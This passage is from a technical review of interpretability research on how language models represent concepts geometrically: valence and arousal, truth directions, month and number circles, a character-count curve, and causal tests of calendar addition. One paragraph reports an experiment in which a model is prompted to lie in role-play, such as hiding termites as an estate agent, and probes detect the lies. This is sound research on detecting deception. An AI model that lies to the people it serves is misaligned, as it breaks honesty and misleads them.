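The valence axis was stable, but when Hollowell applied PCA to the 45 rated emotions alone, arousal no longer matched the second component, and he does not count it as replicated. The size of the third component partly explains this. It accounted for 11.6% of the variance, almost as much as the second, and when two components are this close, a small change in the data can rotate one into the other. For arousal, it is safer to fit a direction to human ratings than to use the second component.

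The first two components explain only 40% of the variance. "Outraged" and "nervous" are both unpleasant, excited emotions, so describing them only by valence and arousal would place them close together. A single vector can work for an individual emotion, even though emotion as a whole needs more than one dimension, because "afraid" is one point in the space, as "Monday" is one point on the circle.

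Work with other methods also finds valence and arousal. *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures* (2025) describes three-dimensional emotion spaces built from SAE features. Each dimension correlated with both valence and arousal ratings, so the two were not neatly separated into one axis each.

Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, asked Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B to name the emotion in Reddit comments. For each pair of emotions, they trained a linear classifier on the activations from correct answers and used its test accuracy as the distance between them. They drew a two-dimensional map that preserved these distances as closely as possible. The map formed a V, with neutral comments at the point, pleasant emotions along one arm and unpleasant ones along the other. The maps matched human ratings better than chance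 in 36 of Gemma's 42 layers and 17 of Mistral's 32.

The V appears because strongly pleasant and strongly unpleasant emotions both tend to be exciting, so valence and arousal are not independent. This dependence alone does not make the plane irreducible. If the arms were perfectly straight, the V would be a mixture, like the dog breeds, with each emotion lying along either a direction for pleasant feelings or a direction for unpleasant ones. Choi and Weber find evidence of a modest curve, which would make this split less exact.

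They also estimated how many dimensions the distances required, and got about 17 for Gemma and between 9 and 14 for Mistral. These numbers are probably too high, because the distance between two emotions stops growing once they are fully separable. Gemma's average classification accuracy was above 0.9 in every layer, so most pairs of emotions were almost equally far apart, and 20 equally distant points always need 19 dimensions.

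### Truth as two directions

Early probes for whether a statement is true worked on ordinary statements and failed on statements containing "not". Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failure with a second direction. They collected true and false statements on six topics, such as "The city of Bhopal is in India", added a negated version of each, and recorded the activation at the last token in layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B. They modelled it as:

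activation = topic average + τ t_G + τ p t_P

Here τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an ordinary statement and −1 for a negated one. The direction t_G always points from false to true, while t_P points from false to true for ordinary statements and from true to false for negated ones.

Suppose t_G is (1, 0) and t_P is (0, 1). Relative to the topic average, true and false ordinary statements are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so the difference of their means points along (1, 1). But true and false negated statements are at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so both project to 0 on that vector. With equal numbers of ordinary and negated statements, the t_P parts cancel and the difference of means points along t_G, which separates true from false for both kinds. In the real model, t_G separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98.

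To count the dimensions, Bürger and colleagues subtracted each topic's average activation, averaged the activations for true and false statements separately within each topic, and applied PCA. With ordinary statements alone, PCA found one large component, which explained about 60% of the variance. When they added negated statements, it found two, which nearly coincided with t_G and t_P. Adding German translations and statements containing "and" or "or" produced no third large component.

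Bürger and colleagues then removed the plane and trained new probes on what was left. A probe trained on ordinary and negated statements about cities no longer worked on other topics. Adding "and" statements to its training data restored some of its ability to judge "and" and "or" statements on other topics, which hints at further structure outside the plane. They therefore claim only that truth takes at least two dimensions.

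This plane is reducible by Engels and colleagues' definition. The product τp is +1 exactly when the statement would be true without its "not". If all four combinations of true or false and ordinary or negated are equally common, τ and τp are independent. Two rows with one vector each can then store the plane, one for "this statement is true" and one for "the claim is true before negation". So this example, unlike the days of the week, gives no reason to store a two-dimensional object.

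Separating the directions also helped in a more realistic test. Bürger and colleagues had LLaMA3-8B-Instruct play roles such as an estate agent whose property has termites, then classified 104 replies that were clearly either lies or honest. All the classifiers had been trained on simple factual statements. The one that used t_G and a direction for negation got 94% right, compared with 90.5% for the difference of means and 79% for an ordinary linear probe.

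Later work suggests that two directions may not be enough. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) trained separate probes for "is true" and "is false" on 16 models and found that their vectors were not exact opposites, so one vector and its negative would not replace both. This is weaker evidence than a third large component would be, because training can also tilt each probe away from different unrelated variation.

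*From Directions to Cones* (2025) reports that the difference of means steers a model's truth judgements well, and that directions at right angles to it also steer them reliably. Some of these directions might work without representing truth, for instance by making the model more likely to answer "true". Researchers have also reported several directions for refusal.

*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) examines how much of the concept of truth a single direction can represent in 14 models. The method subtracts the activations of closely matched true and false statements and takes the main direction of the differences. It needs labels only to decide which end of that direction means "true".

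The number of dimensions may also depend on the layer, the task and the instructions in the prompt. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that truth directions appear in earlier layers for factual questions than for reasoning tasks, and that instructing a model to judge correctness is enough to change their geometry. A count of two dimensions measured on short factual statements at layer 12 may therefore be wrong for a chain of reasoning at layer 20.

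## Finding the shape: circles, helices and curves

The number of dimensions a concept occupies doesn't determine how its values are arranged within them. The seven days of the week, for example, could lie in a plane as a ring, a V or seven scattered clusters. To find the arrangement, researchers record where the model places each value and compare the result with candidate shapes.

### From prompts to centroids

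The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Write a template and run it with every value of the concept. Engels and colleagues used sentences such as "Four months from January is", with 12 months and 12 durations, which makes 144 prompts.
2. Record the activation at one layer and one token, such as the name of the month.
3. Average the activations that share a value. The 12 January prompts give January's centroid, in which the effects of the different durations largely cancel out.
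4. Apply PCA to the centroids and compare their arrangement with candidate shapes.

With templates like this one, months formed a circle in the first two principal components at layer 5 of Llama 3 8B, and weekdays formed one at layer 30 of Mistral 7B.

A plot of only two components can hide part of a shape. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) plotted representations of the weekdays and months from layer 8 of Mistral 7B in three dimensions. The weekdays and the months each form a ring that bends up and down along the third component, so it looks round only in a plot of the first two.

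### Comparing candidate shapes

PCA can miss a shape that lies in directions of weak variation. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, start from the shape instead. Their method, SMDS for short, works out how far apart the values would be on a candidate shape, then looks for a projection of the activations that reproduces those distances:

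minimise the sum over all pairs of ( |W(xᵢ − xⱼ)|² − d(yᵢ, yⱼ)² )²

Here xᵢ is an activation, yᵢ is its label, and W is a matrix that reduces an activation to three numbers. The distance function d defines the shape. For dates, y runs from 0 on 1 January to 1 on 31 December. For a circle, d is 2 sin(πg), where g is the shorter gap between two dates around the year. So 1 January is about 1.41 from 1 April, 2 from 1 July and almost 0 from 31 December. For a straight line, d is the difference between the two labels, which puts 1 January and 31 December farthest apart. For clusters, d is 0 between equal labels and 1 between different ones.

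A score called stress then measures the fit on activations not used to choose W. It is the sum of the squared differences between projected and ideal distances, divided by the sum of the squared ideal distances, so 0 is a perfect fit. To search for a shape, researchers can run the method with several functions d and compare the scores.

Tiblias and colleagues tested seven shapes on small models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families and on two larger Llama models. Each prompt described three people, gave a time for each and ended with a question, such as who took a bus first. These shapes fitted best at the last token of the prompt:

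| What varied | Question | Best shape in most models |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Who was first? | Circle |
| Date | Who was born in a given season? | Clusters |
| Duration, 1 day to 4 years | A comparison of the events | Line with logarithmic spacing |
| Frequency, daily to every 6 years | Who does it more often? | Line with logarithmic spacing |

With logarithmic spacing, a day and a week are about as far apart as a month and several months. But the labels in these tests were also logarithmically spaced, and the researchers acknowledge that this may have produced the result.

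The scores of the candidate shapes were often close. For cities around the world, a sphere always fitted best, but in Llama-3.2-3B it scored 2.29 against 2.12 for the runner-up (scores are −log of the stress, so higher is better). On the time tasks, the researchers needed repeated cross-validation and 500 resamplings of the data to establish a clear order. The method also compares only the shapes on the list, so it can't identify an ellipse or a figure of eight unless someone has specified that shape's distances.

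### Recovering a curve from mixed activations

Centroids work well when a template keeps everything else fixed. The titles of songs and films differ in far more than their release dates, and a centroid for 1975 may average only a few hundred of them. Modell's probe can handle such data. The functions f₁, f₂ and so on that it uses to count dimensions also give the curve itself, once a regression of the activations on each function has found the direction that goes with it:

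φ(z) = u₁f₁(z) + u₂f₂(z) + …

If f₁ is 0.5 and f₂ is −1 for 1975, the curve passes through the point 0.5u₁ − u₂ for that year. Each function has a read vector from the probe and a write vector u from the regression, and the two can differ, as they can for single directions.

The method separates the date from the artist, the language and the rest of the title because, over many examples, anything independent of the date averages out in the regression. To avoid fitting noise, Modell builds the functions from short, smoothly joined pieces and penalizes sharp bends.

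In layer 16 of Llama 2-7B, the best-predicted function of time was almost exactly the year itself. The combinations that pick out single decades were predicted less accurately, with an R² between 0.34 and 0.44 on new examples (1 would be perfect and 0 no better than guessing the average). For the largest models, the method may need tens of thousands of labelled examples, or a preliminary PCA to reduce the number of dimensions.

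### The number helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B represent the numbers from 0 to 99 in addition problems. In GPT-J, the first principal component rose roughly in line with the number. A Fourier transform, which splits a sequence into waves of different periods, also showed strong waves that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. The researchers added a period of 100, partly because that wave was large and partly because people write numbers in base 10. They then modelled the activation for a number a as

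activation = C × (a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), …, cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100))

The list in brackets has nine entries, one for the number itself and two for each period. C is a matrix whose nine columns are directions in activation space. With a single period, the formula describes an ordinary helix, like a coiled spring. With four periods, it combines four circles with one line.

To place 27 on each circle, divide it by the period, take the remainder as a fraction of the period, and multiply by 360°:

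| Period | Remainder | Angle | Cosine | Sine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 180° | −1 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 144° | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 7 | 252° | −0.31 | −0.95 |
| 100 | 27 | 97.2° | −0.13 | 0.99 |

The nine entries for 27 are therefore (27, −1, 0, −0.81, 0.59, −0.31, −0.95, −0.13, 0.99). Multiplying each by its column of C and adding the results gives the predicted activation. For whole numbers, the sine with period 2 is always zero, so only the other eight entries affect the prediction.

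Different circles separate different pairs of numbers. The number 37 has the same angles as 27 for periods 2, 5 and 10, and differs only on the line and on the circle with period 100, where its angle is 133.2°. The numbers 27 and 28 are hard to tell apart on that circle because they are only 3.6° apart, but they are 36° apart on the circle with period 10 and on opposite sides of the circle with period 2. On circles of radius 1, the distance between 27 and 28 is 0.06 for period 100 and 0.62 for period 10.

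To fit C, the researchers reduced the activations to 100 dimensions with PCA, ran a linear regression on the nine entries and mapped the result back to full size. They compared shapes by patching the fitted activation into a sum with a different first number, in place of that number's activation, and measuring how much the logit of the original answer rose. The true activation raised it by 8.34 in GPT-J's best layer, the helix by 7.21, the circles without the line by 6.83, nine principal components by 6.13 and a polynomial by 3.09. PCA keeps the most variance possible in nine dimensions, so the helix must capture something more specific to addition.

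The helix does not capture everything about how GPT-J represents numbers. The nine principal components did better than the helix on three of five other tasks: dividing by 5 and rounding down, multiplying by 1.5, and solving x − a = 0. The first principal component also jumps at 100, which suggests that GPT-J represents three-digit numbers in a different space.

The evidence from the Fourier transform alone is fragile. The wave with period 2 stood out in an analysis of 360 numbers but disappeared in one of 361, possibly because the transform of an odd number of values contains no wave with a period of exactly 2. The patching results are stronger evidence for this period.

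*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B also uses base-10 waves to add months, weekdays and hours. The model could therefore represent a month both as a point on a ring of 12 and through waves with periods such as 10, so finding one shape for a concept does not rule out another.

### The curve that counts characters

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text of a fixed width. To do this, the model must track the number of characters since the last break, although its input contains only tokens. They rewrapped prose to widths from 15 to 150 characters and averaged the activations after layer 2 for each character count from 1 to 150.

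A linear regression, which reads the count from a single direction, predicts it with an R² of 0.985. If all counts were equally common, that would still leave a typical error of about five characters, enough to misjudge whether a short word fits. The 150 averages form a twisting curve that resembles a helix in its first three principal components. Six components account for 95% of their variance, whereas for 150 unrelated points they would account for little more than 4%.

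The curve is a compromise between using few dimensions and keeping neighbouring counts apart. If a model placed all 150 counts on a line from −1 to 1, neighbours would be 0.013 apart, and a little noise would turn 41 into 42. A longer line would give only limited help because the model rescales activations before its layers use them. Giving each count its own dimension would put neighbours 1.41 apart but use 150 dimensions.

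A simplified closed loop, similar to one that Gurnee and colleagues analyse, shows what lies between. Each count's vector has length 1 and consists of a constant and some equally strong waves, where each wave is a cosine and a sine:

| Arrangement of 150 counts | Dimensions | Distance between neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Line from −1 to 1 | 1 | 0.013 |
| Constant and one wave | 3 | 0.034 |
| Constant and two waves | 5 | 0.059 |
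| Constant and three waves | 7 | 0.084 |
| One dimension per count | 150 | 1.41 |

Each faster wave makes the curve bend more, which fits a longer curve into the same small region and spreads the counts out along it. These bends are the ripples. They have a cost, which shows in the cosine between two counts. With two waves it is

(1 + 2 cos θ + 2 cos 2θ) / 5

where θ is the angle between the counts on the loop. The cosine starts at 1, falls to 0 at 72°, reaches −0.25 near 105°, returns to 0 at 144° and rises to 0.2 on the opposite side. Reading with the vector for one count therefore gives weak false signals at counts far away from it. Gurnee and colleagues call this pattern ringing, and they found it both in the averages and in the vectors of probes trained to recognise each count.

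They also reproduced the ringing in a simulation without a language model. Each of 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions attracted its six nearest neighbours on each side and repelled all others, and the points settled into a rippled curve. The language model's curve is open instead of closed, and the model distinguishes high counts less sharply than low ones. Even so, waves explained at most 10% less of the curve's variance than the same number of principal components.

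A curve in several dimensions also lets a matrix slide the counts along it, whereas on a single line a matrix can only stretch or flip them. After the slide, a dot product shows when a count is close to the line width. Several attention heads build the curve together, since each contributes only part of its bend.

Before finding this shape, the researchers tried one-dimensional probes and made little progress. They then noticed that some entries in a dictionary of learned features, similar to an SAE's, were active only for certain ranges, such as 35 to 55 characters. From these entries they learned which quantity to vary.

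### Why these shapes arise

Much of the geometry of calendar words comes from the text that models learn from. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) found in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* that how often two months appear near each other depends mainly on the time between them. March and April appear together about as often as September and October, once the counts are corrected for how common each word is. This property is called translation symmetry, because moving both months forward by the same amount leaves the corrected count roughly unchanged.

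The proof concerns word embedding models such as word2vec, which learn one vector per word from how often pairs of words occur together. Earlier work had shown that these vectors encode the strongest patterns in a table of such pairs. If shifting every month by one place leaves the table unchanged, the shift must also preserve these patterns. Sine and cosine waves with the same period are preserved as a pair, because shifting either one gives a mixture of the two. The vectors for the months therefore consist of such waves.

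Suppose that the association between words fades exponentially with the time between them. For evenly spaced words, the nth wave then has the strength

aₙ = √( 2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²) )

where σ is the time over which the association fades, in units of half a year. With σ = 1, the second wave has 52% of the strength of the first and the third has 35%. The slowest wave is the strongest and comes first in a PCA, which gives the circle. The faster waves appear in later components as ripples. Historical years have a beginning and an end, so their curve stays open, but it ripples in the same way.

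Karkada and colleagues then deleted every entry that paired two months from a co-occurrence table of 25,000 words built from the English Wikipedia. The 1,000-dimensional vectors computed from the remaining entries still placed the months on a circle in the right order, though the researchers left out the ambiguous word "May". The order survives because many other words are seasonal. For example, "ski" appears more often with "December" than with "August", while "beach" appears more often with "August". A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to recover the circle, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

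The deletion test changed a table of word pairs, and nobody retrained a large language model without the deleted sentences. The evidence for large models is that the shapes found in them closely match the predicted ones.

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, reach a similar result with a different method. They trained an autoencoder to compress a list of the words in a passage, drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000, into 1,000 numbers and then reconstruct the list. When two words often occur together, overlap between their vectors helps the reconstruction, although superposition theory usually treats such overlap as noise. For example, a passage that mentions December probably mentions Christmas, so "December" can help reconstruct "Christmas". As a result, vectors for related words move closer together, and the months form a circle.

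The shape also depends on how much a network has to compress its features. Prieto and colleagues gave small autoencoders 12 features whose correlations form a ring. A network that could filter out negative interference arranged the features in a circle when it had fewer than six dimensions, placed them in opposite pairs when it had six to ten, and gave each its own direction when it had 12. The correlations were the same each time, so a concept might form a ring in one model and not in a larger one.

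Word statistics cannot directly explain the count curve, because no word in the text stands for "42 characters since the last line break" and the model has to compute that quantity. An explanation based on what the curve lets the model do fits better. Modell and colleagues point out that if values lie on a simple arc, a dot product can read little more than the value itself. If the curve bends through more dimensions, dot products can read many different functions of the value, such as whether it falls in a certain range.

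They also explain what distance means on such curves. They assume that each value has one point on the curve, and that for nearby values the cosine similarity is a function g of the squared distance between the values. It then follows that

length along the curve = √(−2g′(0)) × distance between the values

The two-wave loop meets these conditions, with g′(0) = −1, so a step of θ radians covers a distance of √2 × θ along the curve. Values 105° apart are separated by 2.6 along the curve, and values on opposite sides by 4.4. But the straight-line distance is 1.58 for the pair 105° apart and only 1.26 for the opposite pair. Ranking pairs of stored centroids by straight-line distance or cosine can therefore give the wrong order when the values are far apart.

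Modell and colleagues measured distance along a curve in GPT-2's activations for the years of the 20th century. They linked each activation to its ten nearest neighbours and followed the links from 1900 onwards. The order of the years along this path matched the calendar almost perfectly, with a rank correlation above 0.99.

### How a search finds shapes that mean little

A smooth curve can pass through any handful of points. A sine and a cosine for each of the periods 7, 3.5 and 2.33 days, plus a constant, make seven functions, which are enough to fit any seven points exactly, including the seven weekday centroids in shuffled order. The number helix fit is safer because it uses nine functions for 100 numbers.

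Supervised projections have the same weakness. A matrix that reduces 4,096 numbers to three has 12,288 adjustable entries. Unless the 12 month centroids line up in some special way, some such matrix will place them on a perfect circle in any given order. Testing it on new sentences may not expose the problem, because new activations for January tend to fall near the old ones. Leaving out whole values is a better test, for instance by fitting ten months and checking where the other two land. Kantamneni and Tegmark ran a test of this kind. They fitted the helix to 80% of the numbers, and it still beat PCA when they patched with the remaining 20%.

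Shuffling labels is a useful control if examples that share a label stay together. In the duration task, Tiblias and colleagues got scores of 2.2 to 2.6 with the real labels and about 0.5 with random ones, which shows that the activations contain information about duration. A test of the order as well would relabel every January as May, every February as October and so on, and require the true order to score higher. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that a helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no effect on the model's answers.

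The order of the points in an ordinary PCA plot is stronger evidence, since PCA does not use the labels. This evidence is stronger for concepts with more values. Seven days can be arranged around a ring in 360 ways, ignoring direction and starting point, and 12 months in about 20 million. Four seasons can be arranged in only three, so they would appear in the right order a third of the time by chance.

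Some shapes appear even in random data. Tiblias and colleagues cite work by Park and colleagues in which categories form the corners of a regular solid. Random directions in 4,096 dimensions are nearly at right angles to each other, so unit vectors along them are typically between 1.40 and 1.43 apart. The vectors for four unrelated words would therefore form a nearly regular tetrahedron. Researchers should compare such an arrangement with one from randomly drawn words before interpreting it.

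Open curves with ripples need a control too. Karkada and colleagues' argument implies that such a curve will appear whenever similarity fades steadily with distance, whatever the reason. Songs from neighbouring years share artists and styles, so their activations could form a smooth timeline even in a model that did not represent the date itself. Repeating the search within a narrower group, such as works by one artist, would guard against this, as it does when counting dimensions.

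A smooth curve through the centroids does not show that the points between them mean anything. However, *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) reports that distances along the weekday and month curves correlate strongly with distances between the model's outputs.

Even a real shape may play no part in the model's calculations. Before training any network, Prieto and colleagues applied PCA to the 12 columns of their data that record which passages mention which month, and the months already formed a circle. A language model could learn that circle from its training text without using it to work out which month comes four months after January.

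## Testing whether the model computes with the shape

GPT-2 has clear circles for the days of the week and the months of the year, but it can't do calendar arithmetic. Engels and colleagues had it complete 49 sentences such as "Two days from Monday is" and 144 such as "Four months from January is". It got 8 of the day sentences and 10 of the month sentences right, about the same as the 7 and 12 expected from guessing.

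Even a model that can do the arithmetic may not use its circle. Later layers multiply an activation by weight matrices, whose output depends on some directions and not on others, and the directions that dominate a PCA plot may be among those that have no effect. Suppose each day's activation has three numbers. The first two give its point on a circle, and the third is its position in the week divided by ten, so Monday is (1, 0, 0.1) and Wednesday is (−0.22, 0.97, 0.3). A PCA plot of the seven days would show a circle, because the first two numbers vary most. But if the next layer uses only the third number, the circle does not affect the answer.

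Patching part of the activation can show whether the model uses the circle. Copying Wednesday's first two numbers into a run about Monday gives (−0.22, 0.97, 0.1). If the model still gives the answer for Monday, it isn't using the circle. A model might also use both the circle and the third number, which would then pull the answer back towards Monday. Setting the third number to its average over the seven days, 0.4, removes this influence because the number is then the same in every run.

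### Replacing the day on its circle

Engels and colleagues ran this kind of test on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, which are much better at the task. They counted an answer as right if the correct day or month had a higher logit than all the others.

| Model | Weekdays (of 49) | Months (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

They intervened at the token that names the starting day or month, in one layer at a time:

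1. Reduce the activations at that token to their first five principal components.
2. Fit a circular probe, which is a linear map from these five numbers to two. It should send each day to its ideal place on a circle, (cos(2πa/7), sin(2πa/7)), where a runs from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday.
3. Choose a different day and move the activation to that day's ideal point.
4. Set the rest of the activation to its average over all prompts.

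As a formula, this is

new activation = h̄ + WᵀP⁺(circle(a′) − PWh̄)

Here h̄ is the average activation, W projects onto the five components, P is the probe, and P⁺ turns a point on the circle back into five numbers. The new activation's only information about the new day comes from the label a′, not from a sentence about that day, so the intervention tests whether an ideal point on the circle is enough to identify the day.

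The researchers tried every other starting day or month in every prompt, for a total of 294 interventions for weekdays and 1,584 for months. They measured the logit of the original answer minus the logit of the new one. In early layers, moving the point on the circle had almost the same effect as replacing the whole activation. The effect decreased around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day or month to the last token.

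The circular intervention also usually beat copying the first five principal components from a prompt about the new day. But this comparison favours the circular intervention, which replaced the rest of the activation with its average. Copying the components left that part unchanged, so it could still encode the original day.

Two further tests support the claim that Mistral reads the day from this plane. In the first, the researchers tried 2,100 combinations of angle and radius in layer 5, with radii from zero to twice the circle's normal radius. The results suggest that the angle encodes the day. The second test used the plane that the sparse autoencoder search found in layer 8. In that layer, it gave an average logit difference of −2.01, compared with −2.58 for a plane fitted to the task (lower is better). In layer 6, the plane fitted in layer 8 had almost no effect, while the autoencoder's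 plane still reached −2.32.

These results show that the circle encodes the starting day, but they don't show how the model adds two days to it. Every method of addition needs the starting day, so changing that day should change the answer whichever method the model uses.

Engels and colleagues suggested that the models may use a trigonometric method such as the "clock" algorithm, which researchers found in small networks trained only on modular addition. On a clock of months, August is at 240° and six months is half a turn, or 180°. They add up to 420°, a full turn plus 60°, which is the position of February. Their evidence was a circle of answers at the last token in layer 25 of Mistral. The circle appeared only after they subtracted everything a regression could predict from the starting day and the number of days separately, and an ordinary PCA plot did not show it.

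### Letting training find the subspace

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues looked for the computation that performs addition in Llama-3.1-8B. They used distributed alignment search (DAS) rather than starting from a shape. DAS trains a subspace to hold one step of a proposed calculation. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS as a form of patching in a transformed basis.

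*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced DAS to replace a slow search through groups of neurons. Older methods assumed that each step of a calculation has its own neurons, while DAS allows a step to be spread across many neurons.

For months, the proposed calculation has a starting month, a number to add and an answer. Take the prompts "two months after April" and "six months after October". If a subspace holds the starting month, then copying that part of the activation from the second run into the first should make the model answer "December", two months after October. The swap is

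new activation = h + R(Rᵀh′ − Rᵀh)

where h comes from the first prompt, h′ comes from the second, and the columns of R span the subspace. The model's weights stay fixed while training adjusts R to make "December" more likely, and likewise for thousands of other pairs.

The score, called interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of swaps that produce the predicted answer. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) explains that a perfect score for every step would mean that all possible interventions have the same effect on the proposed calculation and on the network.

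Each layer of the model has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a set of neurons that processes each token separately. Feucht and colleagues trained separate subspaces for each task and scored them on 512 new pairs of prompts. These were the scores at the last token in layer 18:

| Task | Start, before the MLP | Number to add, before the MLP | Answer, after the MLP |
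|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Ordinary addition | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

Before the MLP, the starting month and the number to add can be swapped separately. After it, the score for the starting month drops by about 80 points, and the answer can be swapped as a whole. The MLP therefore seems to combine the two inputs. For ordinary addition, the two inputs are harder to separate even before the MLP.

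If the model computed the answer by rotating around a circle of months, we would expect a circle of answers at this point. Feucht and colleagues looked for circles using circular probes like those of Engels and colleagues. At the token that names the starting day or month, they consistently found a circle for that day or month across layers. At the last token, they could not reliably find a circle of answers until layers 22 to 25. This is weak evidence against rotation on its own, because PCA also did not reveal the answer circle in Mistral until the researchers had subtracted other influences.

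### Moving a sum from one task to another

Copying activations from one task to another is a stronger test. August is the eighth month, so if the model uses ordinary addition, it should internally compute 8 + 6 = 14 for "six months after August". Feucht and colleagues copied part of this prompt's layer 18 activation into unrelated sums, and the model then answered 14. The copied part was the combined answer subspace for months and addition, which has at most 24 of the activation's 4,096 dimensions.

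Across all the months prompts, the swap produced the predicted sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114 instead of 14. The extra 100 probably appears because calendar sums stay small, so the copied part contains nothing about the hundreds digit. The swap never made the model answer with a month.

A sum of 3 and a sum of 15 both lead to March, but after the swap they always gave different numbers. Both sums have the same position on a 12-month clock, so this is the best evidence that the model isn't using such a clock in layer 18. For questions that the model normally gets wrong, such as "twenty months after October", 63% of the swaps produced the correct sum (30 in this example). This suggests that the model often adds correctly on these questions and makes its mistake when it converts the sum to a month.

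Swaps in the other direction also worked. For example, copying from "6+8=" into any question about months should make the model answer "February". These swaps gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time for months, weekdays and hours, and for months they were about as accurate as the model's ordinary answers.

The model's errors also fit this explanation, but are weaker evidence for it. The model answered every months question correctly when the sum was 12 or less, but only 55% when it was larger. If the model added months as on a clock, going past December should be no harder than any other step. However, in the earlier study Llama 3 8B correctly answered 143 of 144 months questions, 78 of which go past December. That study used a slightly older model and different wording, and compared only the logits of the months, so the difficulty may depend partly on the test.

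### August plus six in base 10

Feucht and colleagues found that layer 18 represents these sums with the same kind of circles as the number helix, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. On the circle with period 10, each unit is 36°. August, as number 8, is at 288°, and six is at 216°. Together they make 504°, which is a full turn plus 144°. This is the angle for 4, 14, 24 and 34, and the other circles narrow these down:

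| Period | Angle for 8 | Angle for 6 | Angle for the sum | Matching numbers up to 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 0° | 0° | All even numbers |
| 5 | 216° | 72° | 288° | 4, 9, 14, 19, 24, 29, 34 |
| 10 | 288° | 216° | 144° | 4, 14, 24, 34 |
| 20 | 144° | 108° | 252° | 14, 34 |
| 50 | 57.6° | 43.2° | 100.8° | 14 |

The largest possible sum in the months task was 36, and 14 is the only number up to that limit that matches every row. Later layers then convert 14 to February, the second month, since 14 − 12 = 2. Feucht and colleagues did not study how the later layers do this.

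To test whether the model computes with the circles, researchers trained linear probes on ordinary sums such as "8+5=" and used them to steer the calendar tasks. For "four months after March", the sum is 3 + 4 = 7, so changing the angles to those for 6 should make the model answer "June" instead of "July". Averaged over prompts, the answers followed the chosen sum for months, weekdays and hours. The probes were not trained on calendar questions, so this is good evidence that ordinary addition and the calendar tasks share a representation.

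However, the researchers had to enlarge the circles to ten times their original size to steer the model, and the results still varied between prompts. Steering worked for most target months on "Seven months after January", but largely failed on "Three months after January". For this reason, the researchers call their story "compelling, but incomplete" in a footnote to *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* (2026), a plain-language account from Goodfire, the interpretability company where many of them work. Activations so far from normal might change the answer in ways that play little part when the model runs without steering.

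Yudin (2026) independently repeated some of this work in *Algorithms in a real LLM*, a blog post without peer review. Steering produced the intended answer in 55% of weekday cases and 65% of month cases, far above chance, and enlarging the circles fivefold worked better than enlarging them tenfold. Yudin then deleted the twelve probe directions, two for each period, from the activation at layer 18. Accuracy fell only from 69% to 67% on weekdays, from 66% to 62% on months and from 92% to 86% on addition.

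These directions can therefore change the answer, but the model hardly seems to need them. But in another of Yudin's tests, which used newly trained probes, deleting twelve directions from layer 18 alone cut weekday accuracy to about 25%. The post does not explain the difference, so it is unclear how much the model depends on the circles that probes find in this layer.

### The neurons that add

The evidence from individual neurons does not depend on enlarged circles. Each neuron in an MLP adds a multiple of its own fixed vector to the activation. Feucht and colleagues selected the neurons in layer 18 whose vectors lie to a large extent in the answer subspace for ordinary addition. There were 28 of them, about 0.2% of the layer's neurons. They then measured accuracy with these neurons switched off, and with every other neuron in that MLP switched off instead:

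| Task | Normal | Only the 28 active | The 28 switched off | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary addition | 94.6% | 86.4% | 24.1% | 0.5% |
| Months | 81.3% | 77.8% | 36.8% | 8.3% |
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 89.8% | 40.8% | 14.3% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 80.6% | 50.7% | 4.2% |

The calendar questions here add at most one full cycle. The 28 neurons account for most of this MLP's contribution, but accuracy stays well above chance without them, so other parts of the model must also contribute. Yudin's deletions suggest that layers 19 to 22 also carry usable copies of the sum.

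The neurons form groups, one for each period. Neurons in the period-10 group, for instance, respond the same way to 06:00 and 16:00. Within a group, the neurons' vectors add up to an arrow on the circle with that period, and the arrow's angle gives the sum. The period-2 group has two neurons, which track whether the sum is odd or even. Switching off just these two made the model more likely to choose an answer next to the right one.

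Each neuron multiplies two readings of the activation, which may explain how it combines the inputs. In the hours task, 17 of the 28 neurons take one reading mostly from the starting time and the other mostly from the number of hours to add. Multiplication is useful here because

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

and adding separate readings of a and b can't produce these products.

### What the calendar circle does

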